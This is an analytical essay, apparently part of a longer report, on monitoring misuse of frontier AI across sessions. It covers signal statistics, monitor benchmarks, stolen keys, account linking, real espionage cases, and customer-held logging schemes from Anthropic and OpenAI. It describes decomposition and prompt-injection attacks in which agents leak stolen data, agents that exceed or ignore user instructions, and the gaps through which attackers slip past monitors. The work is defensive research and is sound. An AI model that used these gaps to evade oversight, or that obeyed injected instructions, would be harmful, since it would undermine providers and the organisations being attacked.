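The points should reflect how strong each piece of evidence is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of a signal if the user is misusing access, divided by its probability if the user is honest. Suppose a provider tracks ten signals, such as work at unusual hours or a sudden interest in unfamiliar systems. In a given month, each appears for 50 per cent of misusers and 10 per cent of honest users, so its likelihood ratio is 5. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999 before anyone looks at the signals. Bayes' rule then gives

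odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*₁₀

where each *L* is the ratio for one signal. A signal that appears multiplies the odds by 5. One that doesn't appear multiplies them by 50/90, or about 0.56, because its absence is mild evidence of innocence.

| Signals present, out of ten | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 165 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 13,400 | 57% |
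| 10 | 9.8 million | 99.9% |

Ten signals that are nearly worthless individually can together make misuse almost certain. But a typical misuser shows only five of them, and the probability of misuse is then 1.6 per cent, which may justify a closer look but not a suspension.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, both among misusers and among honest users. Real signals often share a cause. For example, a team responding to a break-in works at night, sends far more requests than usual and examines unfamiliar systems, all in the same week. If the ten signals always appeared together, they would amount to one signal, so the odds would rise by a factor of only 5 and the probability of misuse would be 0.05 per cent instead of 99.9 per cent. If they came in three independent groups, the factor would be 5³ = 125 and the probability 1.2 per cent.

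Even a rare event can make the calculation badly wrong if it sets off many signals at once. If the signals were independent, an honest user would show all ten in one month out of ten billion. But suppose one honest user in 1,000 has an emergency in a given month that sets off all ten. A misuser whose signals are independent shows all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, which is also about one in 1,000. Seeing all ten would then be no evidence of misuse. A provider therefore needs to measure how often signals occur together in legitimate work, as well as how often each occurs.

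### How much memory helps

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared monitors that judge prompts with monitors that judge users in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that models refuse to answer and broke them into harmless-looking parts. They did the same with questions that models answer freely. They scored the monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

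Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, could barely tell the two sets of parts apart, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of up to 400, and had a model read them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model. Keeping earlier prompts evidently helps most when the model can work out how they fit together. The monitors became less precise as harmless requests made up more of a user's history, and the design assumes that the provider can trace each request to a single user.

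Newer work has concentrated on what a monitor should remember. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that giving a monitor more to read is not enough. One monitor judged each session alone, and another read every message from all sessions in order. Both lost about half their recall on a set of scenarios that included attacks visible only across sessions, even though the full log fit well within the model's context window. A monitor that kept only the 50 highest-ranked fragments lost less recall. Each set had only 54 scenarios and the test used one family of models, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

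*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) replaces the stored excerpts with a checklist. Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. After every session, a model checks which components the assistant produced and ticks them off on that user's checklist. Ticks are permanent, so repeated or unrelated sessions don't change the checklist. The monitor flags the user when a set fraction of any project's components are ticked. The paper compares three monitors on 336 scenarios.

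| What the monitor judges | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The checklist | 75.0% | about 95% |

(The last precision figure was calculated from the published recall and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.) The large gain comes from having any memory across sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, the three-point difference between the checklist and the stored messages is about five cases, too few to show which is better. The checklist also cannot detect a project that no expert has described.

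Applying this to privileged access is harder, because the harmless cases in the test included ordinary public conversations with ChatGPT. An approved penetration tester may legitimately do everything on a hacking checklist within a month, so the provider would have to combine the checklist with flags for activity outside the approved scope.

### When a monitor should raise the alarm

A monitor that recognises an attack after the data has gone can't prevent the loss, though it is still useful for an audit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) therefore tests when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. The benchmark contains 6,219 traces, which are records of an AI agent exchanging messages with a user and with tools such as email.

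The benchmark has two tracks. In the decomposition track, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. This track has 582 harmful traces, 583 harmless ones, another 582 harmful traces with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses partway through. In the prompt injection track, the user is honest, but a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 traces and ignores it in 947. The starting material came from two earlier datasets, and Gemma 4, a Google model, wrote the rest, including the tools' replies, so no real system was involved.

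The researchers gave each harmful trace a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

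For the decomposition track, Claude Opus 5 labelled the start of the window without seeing where the source dataset placed the final harm. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 traces. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 traces and chose the same message as Opus 5 in 27 of them, so the start of harm is partly a matter of judgement. For the injection track, a fixed rule placed the start where the agent first committed to the injected instruction. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition and two for injection.

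The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompts given to general models, and two specialised safety classifiers, one of them with two policies. They ran all the prompts on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and the three core prompts on further models. The table shows four of the monitors on Gemma 4, each allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless traces. Recall is the share of harmful traces flagged at any point, and "in window" is the share first flagged inside the harm window.

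| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything so far, judges the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracts suspicious quotes, then judges them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

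The monitor that judged intent did no better than guessing on prompt injection, and its false positive rate never fell below 63 per cent. This is probably because the malicious instruction also appears in harmless traces, where the agent ignores it. Monitors that judge the agent's actions avoid this error. The distinction between malicious content and malicious actions also matters for approved security work, where a malware analyst may paste malicious code into nearly every session.

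On decomposition, most flags outside the window came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may still help an auditor decide whom to review, so recall matters more for that use. But if a system stops agents automatically, an early flag interrupts work that is not yet harmful and may never become so. The in-window figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same traces they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's in-window share on decomposition fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

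The monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of traces on most models when the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider looking for misuse might disagree, since the user still made the request.

Two features of the benchmark limit what it implies for cross-session monitoring. Each trace is one continuous run, so a monitor can read all the evidence without connecting sessions or accounts. A 10 per cent false positive rate is also far too high for routine use.

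### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals a security tester's login also gets the access the provider approved for that tester. The provider has already vetted the account, and its owner regularly asks for exploit code, so each of the thief's requests may look ordinary. The evidence is a change in how the account is used, such as a new network, different software sending the requests, or a new kind of target.

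Attackers have recently used stolen keys for weeks at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who took a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, blending the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Replacing keys weekly, as Anthropic requires in its cyber programme, would probably have ended the three-week misuse sooner.

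Small changes in usage take longer to detect than large ones. Suppose an account uses 400,000 tokens on an average working day, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 100,000. A thief who adds 50,000 a day shifts the total by half a standard deviation, too little to notice on any single day. An average over *n* days varies less, with a standard deviation of 100,000/√*n*. After 36 working days, the shift is three times this smaller standard deviation, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But 36 working days is over seven weeks, longer than either of the thefts above lasted. Honest workloads also drift, so a provider that relied on volume alone would often detect thefts late and mistake honest changes for theft.

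Comparing an account's activity with that of its owner's colleagues can help a provider tell whether a change reflects theft or a new project. If all ten testers at a firm start examining a power company's systems in the same week, the firm probably has a new client. If only one account does so, at hours when its owner is usually offline, theft is more likely. The provider can also use colleagues' activity as a baseline for a new employee with no history. The method fails if the thief had the account from the start, because the provider would treat the thief's behaviour as normal.

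Privileged accounts are an obvious target. Anthropic reports that some groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

### Linking accounts

If one person uses several accounts, keeping a separate memory for each one splits the evidence. Providers can link accounts through shared infrastructure, payment details or content. For example, two accounts may log in through the same unusual server, pay with the same card, or work from the same list of targets.

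According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which would look modest on its own. Anthropic uses metadata to identify accounts that belong to such networks, then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so it can act against all the accounts together.

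Every kind of link between accounts has innocent explanations. Colleagues share an office network and a company card. Similar prompts may come from the same software, since several of the unconnected groups in Anthropic's report used the public attack tool PentAGI or something derived from it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a monitor needs reliable links between identities, because wrongly splitting one user's record can hide misuse and wrongly merging several users' records can block honest people.

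Wrongly merging accounts can make honest users look like a misuser. Each of the ten signals appears for 10 per cent of honest users in a month. If a provider merges seven honest users into one record, the chance that the record contains a given signal is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent, which is slightly higher than for a real misuser.

A single account can also conceal many people. Anthropic found that one account, which had produced a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, shared servers with a banned group of fake accounts. The link was correct, but the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A running summary of that account would have combined their activity as if it came from one person.

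### The operation against about 50 organisations

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a long espionage operation, which the company calls GTG-10007. The operators spoke Chinese and were probably based in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted roughly 50 organisations, including education, energy and finance companies and several government agencies. They took students' personal data from an education technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

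The work was spread over many agents and sessions, so a monitor with no memory of earlier sessions would miss the campaign. A lead agent divided tasks among many other agents working in parallel. The operators kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue the campaign. Separate streams of work covered break-ins, reconnaissance, malware and the search for unknown flaws in security products. Thirteen further agents collected documents on a schedule, without supervision.

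Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the group and added monitoring for related activity, but too late to prevent the data thefts. It does not say which signals exposed the operation or how long detection took. The operation presumably ran for at least a month, since one workflow found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in that time. For comparison, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection of an earlier Chinese operation to mid-September 2025.

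Other cases in the September report show how such investigations begin. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The investigation of an influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers. Cross-session analysis may therefore be most useful after an ordinary flag or a complaint gives investigators a place to start.

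This evidence does not show that Anthropic can detect misuse of its most privileged access. The cyber cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. There may have been none, or the monitoring may have missed it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites GTG-10007 as an example of what a newer Anthropic system is meant to catch. The system, now in public beta, looks for malicious patterns across requests and sends alerts to the customer's own security team.

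Comparing sessions can also be too slow. In another case in Anthropic's report, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that compared sessions once a day would probably have found that attack only after it had succeeded.

### Time, other providers and chance matches

A monitor can combine only the evidence the provider has kept. Suppose a misuser shows all ten signals, spread evenly over 100 days. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days has about three of them at any time, so its estimate of the probability of misuse stays near 0.02 per cent. If the customer's terms allow it, the provider could keep a score or checklist after deleting the prompts. This would let the monitor count older signals, and a checklist reveals far less than the original text.

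Splitting work between providers has a similar effect. If two providers each observe five of the ten signals, each calculates a 1.6 per cent probability of misuse, although their combined evidence would give 99.9 per cent. Anthropic's report describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and images. The platform behind the chikungunya request was later modified to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies in both cases, but only after its own investigation had found the misuse.

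A ban may also interrupt misuse only briefly. The operator of that platform regained access within days of the May bans and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with ZDR. Unless the provider can link the new accounts to the old ones, the monitor starts with no history for them.

False positives increase as the provider compares more accounts and repeats its checks. Among *n* accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 accounts make about 50 million. A test that wrongly links one pair in 100,000 would create about 500 false links among 10,000 accounts and about 50,000 among 100,000 accounts. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest user on 0.1 per cent of days and its errors are independent, it will flag about 22 per cent of honest users at least once in 250 working days.

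The most privileged tiers produce fewer false links because they have few users. A Red Team grant with the full 75 users has only 2,775 pairs of users, so the same linking test would produce a false link in about one such grant in 36.

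## Monitoring records that the customer keeps

Monitoring across sessions requires a record of past requests, but many customers with sensitive work don't want a provider to keep one. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer to leave the records in storage that the customer controls and search them there with software. The providers' staff do not read the text. If the software finds possible misuse, the customer investigates, which is sensible as long as the customer is honest.

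### The argument for customer storage

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only when a monitor examines several requests together.
2. A monitor can do that only if someone has stored a record of the earlier requests.
3. Many regulated customers cannot let a provider store or read their content.
4. The records should therefore stay under the customer's control while the provider's automated systems analyse them.

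The campaign against about 50 organisations is good evidence that misuse can be spread across sessions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information, which is almost true by definition. This information can be much smaller than a full transcript. Some monitors need only a running risk score or a checklist, but nobody can later recover what the user wrote from either.

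Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why regulated firms objected to the provider storing their data. A firm that adds a data vendor may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic says only that these firms found data retention "difficult", so some might have accepted it for a model they badly wanted.

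Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only where to keep the records, not who should read the ones that the software flags. An outside reviewer with the right clearances, acceptable to both sides, could review those records. Anthropic gives the job to the customer because the customer's staff already have the training and clearance.

### How Anthropic's 30-day rule led to customer storage

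Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models, and from future frontier models, for 30 days. It planned to use the data to detect new kinds of cyberattack and promised not to train on it. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company predicted customers would dislike the rule and that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

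Customers of Amazon Bedrock had a particular grievance, because some had chosen it to keep their data inside Amazon's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available on Bedrock for only three days before Amazon Web Services (AWS) withdrew it on June 12, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. Customers who had turned on data sharing for their whole account during that time then had to restore the zero-retention default themselves. AWS has since brought Fable back on different terms.

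On August 19, OpenAI previewed a way to keep zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models rather than follow Anthropic's rule. Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a financial-sector security group worked on the design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when, if ever, a person may look at the data.

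The new scheme is for businesses. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models. An individual researcher on such a plan therefore leaves a record with Anthropic, but a bank can avoid leaving one under the new scheme.

Anthropic also gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The public beta of EFS opened on November 23, so for twelve weeks those customers could use the models with only the older safeguards, which screen each request separately. Anyone at those companies who spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests had a good chance of escaping Anthropic's automated monitoring.

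### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some of the first EFS customers have privileged access. For example, FIS, a payments technology company, tests its own systems with Anthropic's most advanced models through Project Glasswing. FIS told Anthropic that it would use EFS to keep the retained data in its own cloud account and send flags directly to its security team.

A company in that position first sets up storage with Amazon or Google, decides who can open it, turns on audit logging and creates the encryption keys. When an employee sends a prompt, the usual real-time safeguards still apply. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that Anthropic then transfers the prompt and response to the company's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Because Anthropic creates the record, an employee cannot avoid monitoring by not logging a request.

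Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses. The reasoning is useful when an agent exceeds its instructions, because it may show whether the user asked for the extra step. According to the same documentation, the company's own staff cannot read the records directly because Anthropic stores them in a protected format.

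The customer must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Automated systems then search these records for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. If "15-minute" refers to the length of a scan, the wait between scans could be much longer, and an attack might finish before the next one.

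A suspicious pattern produces a Safety Case, an alert that contains a harm category, a status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The company's security team can collect it from cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts. The team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Since staff cannot read the protected records directly, they presumably need a tool that can, or logs of their own that they can match to the transcript IDs.

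Anthropic receives an alert too, along with monitoring metadata, but no content. Wells Fargo says it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, according to the September announcement. A customer could hold the keys and still let Anthropic's staff review flags. For most vetted security firms, this arrangement may be better for public safety, but the firms have little commercial reason to choose it.

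The scheme also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the standard route for prompts, but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent. If an employee did half of a project through batch processing, the evidence of that half would be kept elsewhere, and a monitor that searched only the customer's storage would miss it.

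### When a cloud company runs the safeguards

Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its data does not have to trust another company with it, but Anthropic has less direct access to the evidence than it would on its own platform.

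According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if a customer does not use EFS, AWS keeps all of its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, analyses it automatically and may have its own staff review what a classifier flags. AWS does not share the records with Anthropic. Customers eligible for EFS, however, have ZDR on Bedrock until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will store their traffic as well. Until then, if an eligible customer has not yet set up EFS, a cross-session monitor has no records to search.

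For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. This saves storage and protects privacy, but it leaves AWS no traffic to search when every request in an attack looks harmless.

When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer that doesn't answer. An honest firm that neglects its inbox could therefore lose access, and a thief who controlled the inbox could answer in the firm's name.

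### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing (PSP). It looks for repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and agents that go beyond what the user intended, for example by continuing after the user has told them to stop. OpenAI's data terms now describe two versions, which differ mainly in where the content is stored.

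In ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the customer has to set up storage that it controls and meet further technical requirements listed in OpenAI's setup guide. Automated systems analyse related interactions there. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can appeal, and it may send OpenAI some of the content to support its case.

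Suppose a testing firm's agent has spent a week looking for a way into a hospital network. OpenAI might see something like "cybersecurity, high severity" next to the firm's account number. The firm can see which hospital the agent targeted, which employee started the agent and whether the hospital had agreed to the test. If the hospital had agreed, the firm can send OpenAI the signed authorisation and ask it to lift any restriction.

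Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI itself stores the content, so the customer cannot delete the records. The terms refer customers to Appendix A of a technical white paper for details.

Under the current terms, OpenAI encrypts the logs, and its staff may read them only if the law requires it. In August, OpenAI described an option under development in which it would store the content, but the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. OpenAI would then need the customer's help to read the content, even when the law required it.

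Both companies ask customers to trust that the software which reads their content reports nothing more than it should. Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible but that verifying them is the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two techniques that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, so that even the machine's operator cannot see the data inside. With remote attestation, the processor produces a signed fingerprint of the program, which the customer can compare with the version it agreed to.

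Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every change to the program changes its fingerprint. A provider that discovers a new kind of attack wants to update its monitor the same day, but a bank may want weeks to check the new version. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them. Any monitor would then also have to run inside the protected system, because OpenAI would have no readable copy of the prompts elsewhere.

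### How the two schemes compare

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where and for how long the company stores it, and what the company does with it. An auditor also needs to know who reads flagged content and who can act on it. The table assumes that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

| | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
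|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Customer | Customer | OpenAI |
| What the provider's staff receive | Alert and monitoring metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who reviews flagged content | Customer's security team | Customer, in its own systems | Customer, in its own systems |
| Who decides what to do | Customer first; Anthropic's usage policies still apply | OpenAI can impose sanctions; customer can appeal | OpenAI can impose sanctions; customer can appeal |

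In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. They now differ only in emphasis. OpenAI presents its signal as a basis for enforcement, while Anthropic presents the Safety Case as something for the customer to resolve and report on.

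### A rogue employee

Customer review works best against an employee who misuses privileged access without the employer's knowledge. The employer already holds the authorisation for each test and can ask the tester's manager about anything unclear. It may therefore need only five minutes to confirm whether a test was authorised, which is the hardest fact for a provider to establish.

However, the employer needs to keep the suspect away from the evidence. In a firm with five testers, the person who receives the Safety Case may have caused it or may work closely with the person who did. A firm can reduce this risk by sending cases to its legal or compliance staff and by denying testers permission to change or delete the stored records. A firm too small to separate testing from case review gains much less from customer review.

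An honest employer may still hesitate to report what it finds. If it tells the provider that one of its testers broke into a stranger's system, it risks losing access for the whole team. It may prefer to dismiss the tester quietly and mark the case as a false alarm. Providers could encourage reporting by promising not to punish a firm that promptly reports an employee and removes that person's access. Without such a promise, the number of confirmed cases will probably understate how often employees misuse their access.

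### A stolen key

A firm whose key has been stolen wants to find the thief as much as the provider does. EFS checks specifically for signs of stolen credentials, and Anthropic cites this kind of theft as one reason for storing traffic. If the thief uses the key for requests that EFS covers, those requests are saved in the firm's storage along with its staff's. The firm can then compare them with its staff's working hours and devices, cancel the key and work out what the thief did.

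The main weakness is the delay before somebody reads an alert. Suppose a thief starts using a key at six on a Friday evening and an alert arrives an hour later. If nobody on the security team opens it until nine on Monday morning, the thief has had 63 hours, about 20 times as long as the cloud takeover in Anthropic's September report took. A provider that received a high-severity alert about stolen credentials could automatically pause the key until somebody at the firm confirmed it was safe. The provider would not need to read any content, and a mistaken pause would disrupt the firm far less than suspending the whole organisation.

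The arrangement is also weaker against a thief who has keys from several firms. If the thief splits a campaign evenly across five firms and the software searches each firm's storage separately, no monitor has all the evidence. Alerts with only a category and a severity would not show that the five incidents were related, so the provider would have to connect them through metadata such as a shared network address.

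### When the customer is the wrongdoer

The main objection to customer review is that the people reviewing an alert may be the ones misusing the access. Suppose the directors of a security-testing firm sell break-ins and pass them off as approved tests. EFS detects a suspicious pattern and sends a Safety Case to the firm's security team, which reports that the client had agreed to the work. Anthropic has the alert and the team's report, but not the transcripts that might contradict the report.

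The harm category and transcript numbers in each case also show the firm which activity attracted attention, so it can change its methods and see whether the alerts stop. A provider that keeps the records and reviews them itself can flag activity without the firm knowing.

A customer that misuses its access may also be able to destroy the evidence. It owns the storage and controls the keys, so it could delete records or withdraw the key unless the provider can technically prevent this. The provider could at least detect deletions by keeping a fingerprint of every record, which is a short code calculated from the record's content that doesn't reveal the content. A fingerprint with no matching record would show that a record had been deleted or altered. Neither company's announcement describes such a check.

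The usual reply is that providers don't have to take the customer's word. OpenAI keeps the category and severity of each alert and can restrict access on that basis, and Anthropic receives its own alert. The number of alerts can also be useful. If firms of a certain size average two high-severity alerts a month, and alerts arise independently, an ordinary firm has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing ten or more in a month, so a provider would be right to ask questions about a firm that did. Real firms vary more than this calculation assumes, because one large contract can set off many alerts at once.

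The customer's verdicts are much less informative than the number of alerts. Most flags at honest firms are false, so a firm that dismisses all of them looks normal. Suppose 95 per cent of cases at honest firms are false alarms. An honest firm with 20 cases then has a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of correctly dismissing them all. That chance falls below 5 per cent only after 59 consecutive dismissals, and a careful wrongdoer could avoid such a run by admitting to a minor case now and then.

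In the most privileged tiers, an alert's category and severity are also a poor way to tell approved work from crime, because an authorised security test of a hospital and an unauthorised attack on it may produce the same alert.

The provider's best response is to demand the flagged transcripts and the signed authorisation, and to restrict access if the firm refuses. OpenAI could also use Safety Retention, though the written notice would warn the firm. These powers make it much less naive to rely on customer review, but they depend on the provider choosing the right firm to question.

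Vetting also reduces the problem, since both schemes are open only to eligible customers. A large bank, for example, is unlikely to be a criminal enterprise. But a legitimate customer can still have a conflict of interest. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with ZDR. Under customer review, a partner like that would receive alerts about its own paying customers and would lose revenue by acting on them. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, told Anthropic that under EFS its customers' data and identities would always stay with Cognition. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to investigate one of those customers if Cognition failed to.

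How much the conflict of interest matters depends on how often the organisation itself is to blame. Let *d* be the share of misuse cases in which the customer is the wrongdoer and conceals what it finds. Let *s*ₚ be the share of flagged misuse that the provider's reviewers would recognise, and *s*꜀ the share that an honest customer's reviewers would recognise and report. Customer review finds more misuse than provider review when

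(1 − *d*) × *s*꜀ > *s*ₚ, or equivalently *d* < 1 − *s*ₚ/*s*꜀

Suppose the provider recognises only 40 per cent of cases because it lacks the contracts, while an honest customer reports 90 per cent. Customer review is then better as long as fewer than 56 per cent of cases involve a guilty organisation. If honest customers report only half of cases because they fear losing access, that limit falls to 20 per cent. These rates are invented, and the formula counts all cases equally. A company that organises attacks may do far more harm than an employee who strays beyond a contract, so a provider might reasonably insist on its own review even when a much smaller share of cases involves a guilty organisation.

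Either scheme is an improvement in all three situations for a customer that would otherwise have ordinary ZDR, because the provider gains a signal about patterns across requests that it would otherwise lack. But both schemes reduce oversight of a customer in a top access tier that would otherwise have accepted storage and human review by the provider. The case for keeping provider review is strongest for top-tier customers, because they use the most permissive models and are few enough for staff to handle.

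### Records of when Anthropic's staff read customer content

Many customers still let Anthropic store their content, and its cyber programme requires human review of flags by default. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives eligible customers a record each time an Anthropic employee views covered content. The record includes the time, the employee's department, the message number and whether the reason was a safety review or the investigation of an incident affecting the customer.

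Logging reviewers' activity is sensible because they are also privileged users, with access to other companies' secrets. But the record does not name the reviewer. If one reviewer opened a competitor's prompts every week out of curiosity, that customer would see repeated views by the Safeguards team, and only Anthropic could tell that they came from one person.

The service does not log automated processing. An empty feed means no employee has viewed the covered content, but classifiers and other programs may have analysed all of it. A customer whose EFS review is fully automated should therefore see an empty feed, however often the software scans its records.

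Events can also arrive up to two business days late, which makes the feed unsuitable as a live alarm. If a reviewer opens a message at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the customer may not learn of it until 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The delay can help an investigator by giving them some time to act before a dishonest customer finds out.

Coverage is limited to the Messages API and Claude Code sessions, including those on Claude Platform on AWS. It excludes batch processing, uploaded files, the Claude apps, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Firms that serve Claude to their own end users cannot enable it. Customers who hold their own encryption keys can also check their cloud company's log of key use. However, Anthropic's systems keep keys in memory for short periods, so a single read may not leave a separate entry.

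Anthropic can also preserve evidence it has stored under a customer's key. If a safety review confirms severely harmful content, staff can re-encrypt a copy under a different key, so the customer can no longer make it unreadable by withdrawing their own. This would remove much of the risk that a guilty customer destroys records. However, preservation always follows a human review, and fully automated review under EFS does not include one by Anthropic's staff. This protection may therefore be unavailable for the customers best placed to destroy evidence.

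Whenever Anthropic views or preserves a message, the customer's feed records the action and the message's number. This gives an honest company a useful check on Anthropic, but a dishonest company also learns that it is under investigation and which message to explain away.

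## Dividing audit effort when users know they are watched

A dishonest customer can change its methods if it learns which message attracted attention, or even if it only knows that audits take place. The detection rates worked out so far assume that people behave the same whether or not anyone checks. In practice, the risk of being caught will deter some users from misusing their access, while others will work out what triggers a flag and avoid it.

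### When the risk of an audit deters misuse

Suppose a user gains *b* from misuse that the provider never detects, and loses *F* if the provider does detect it. *F* covers everything that follows, such as lost access, lost clients and possibly prosecution. If *q* is the probability of detection, misuse is worth (1 − *q*)*b* − *qF* to the user on average. It stops being worthwhile when

*q* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *F*)

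With *b* = 1, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a user who stands to lose 9, but a user who stands to lose 1 must face a 50 per cent chance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as a calculation of gains and risks.

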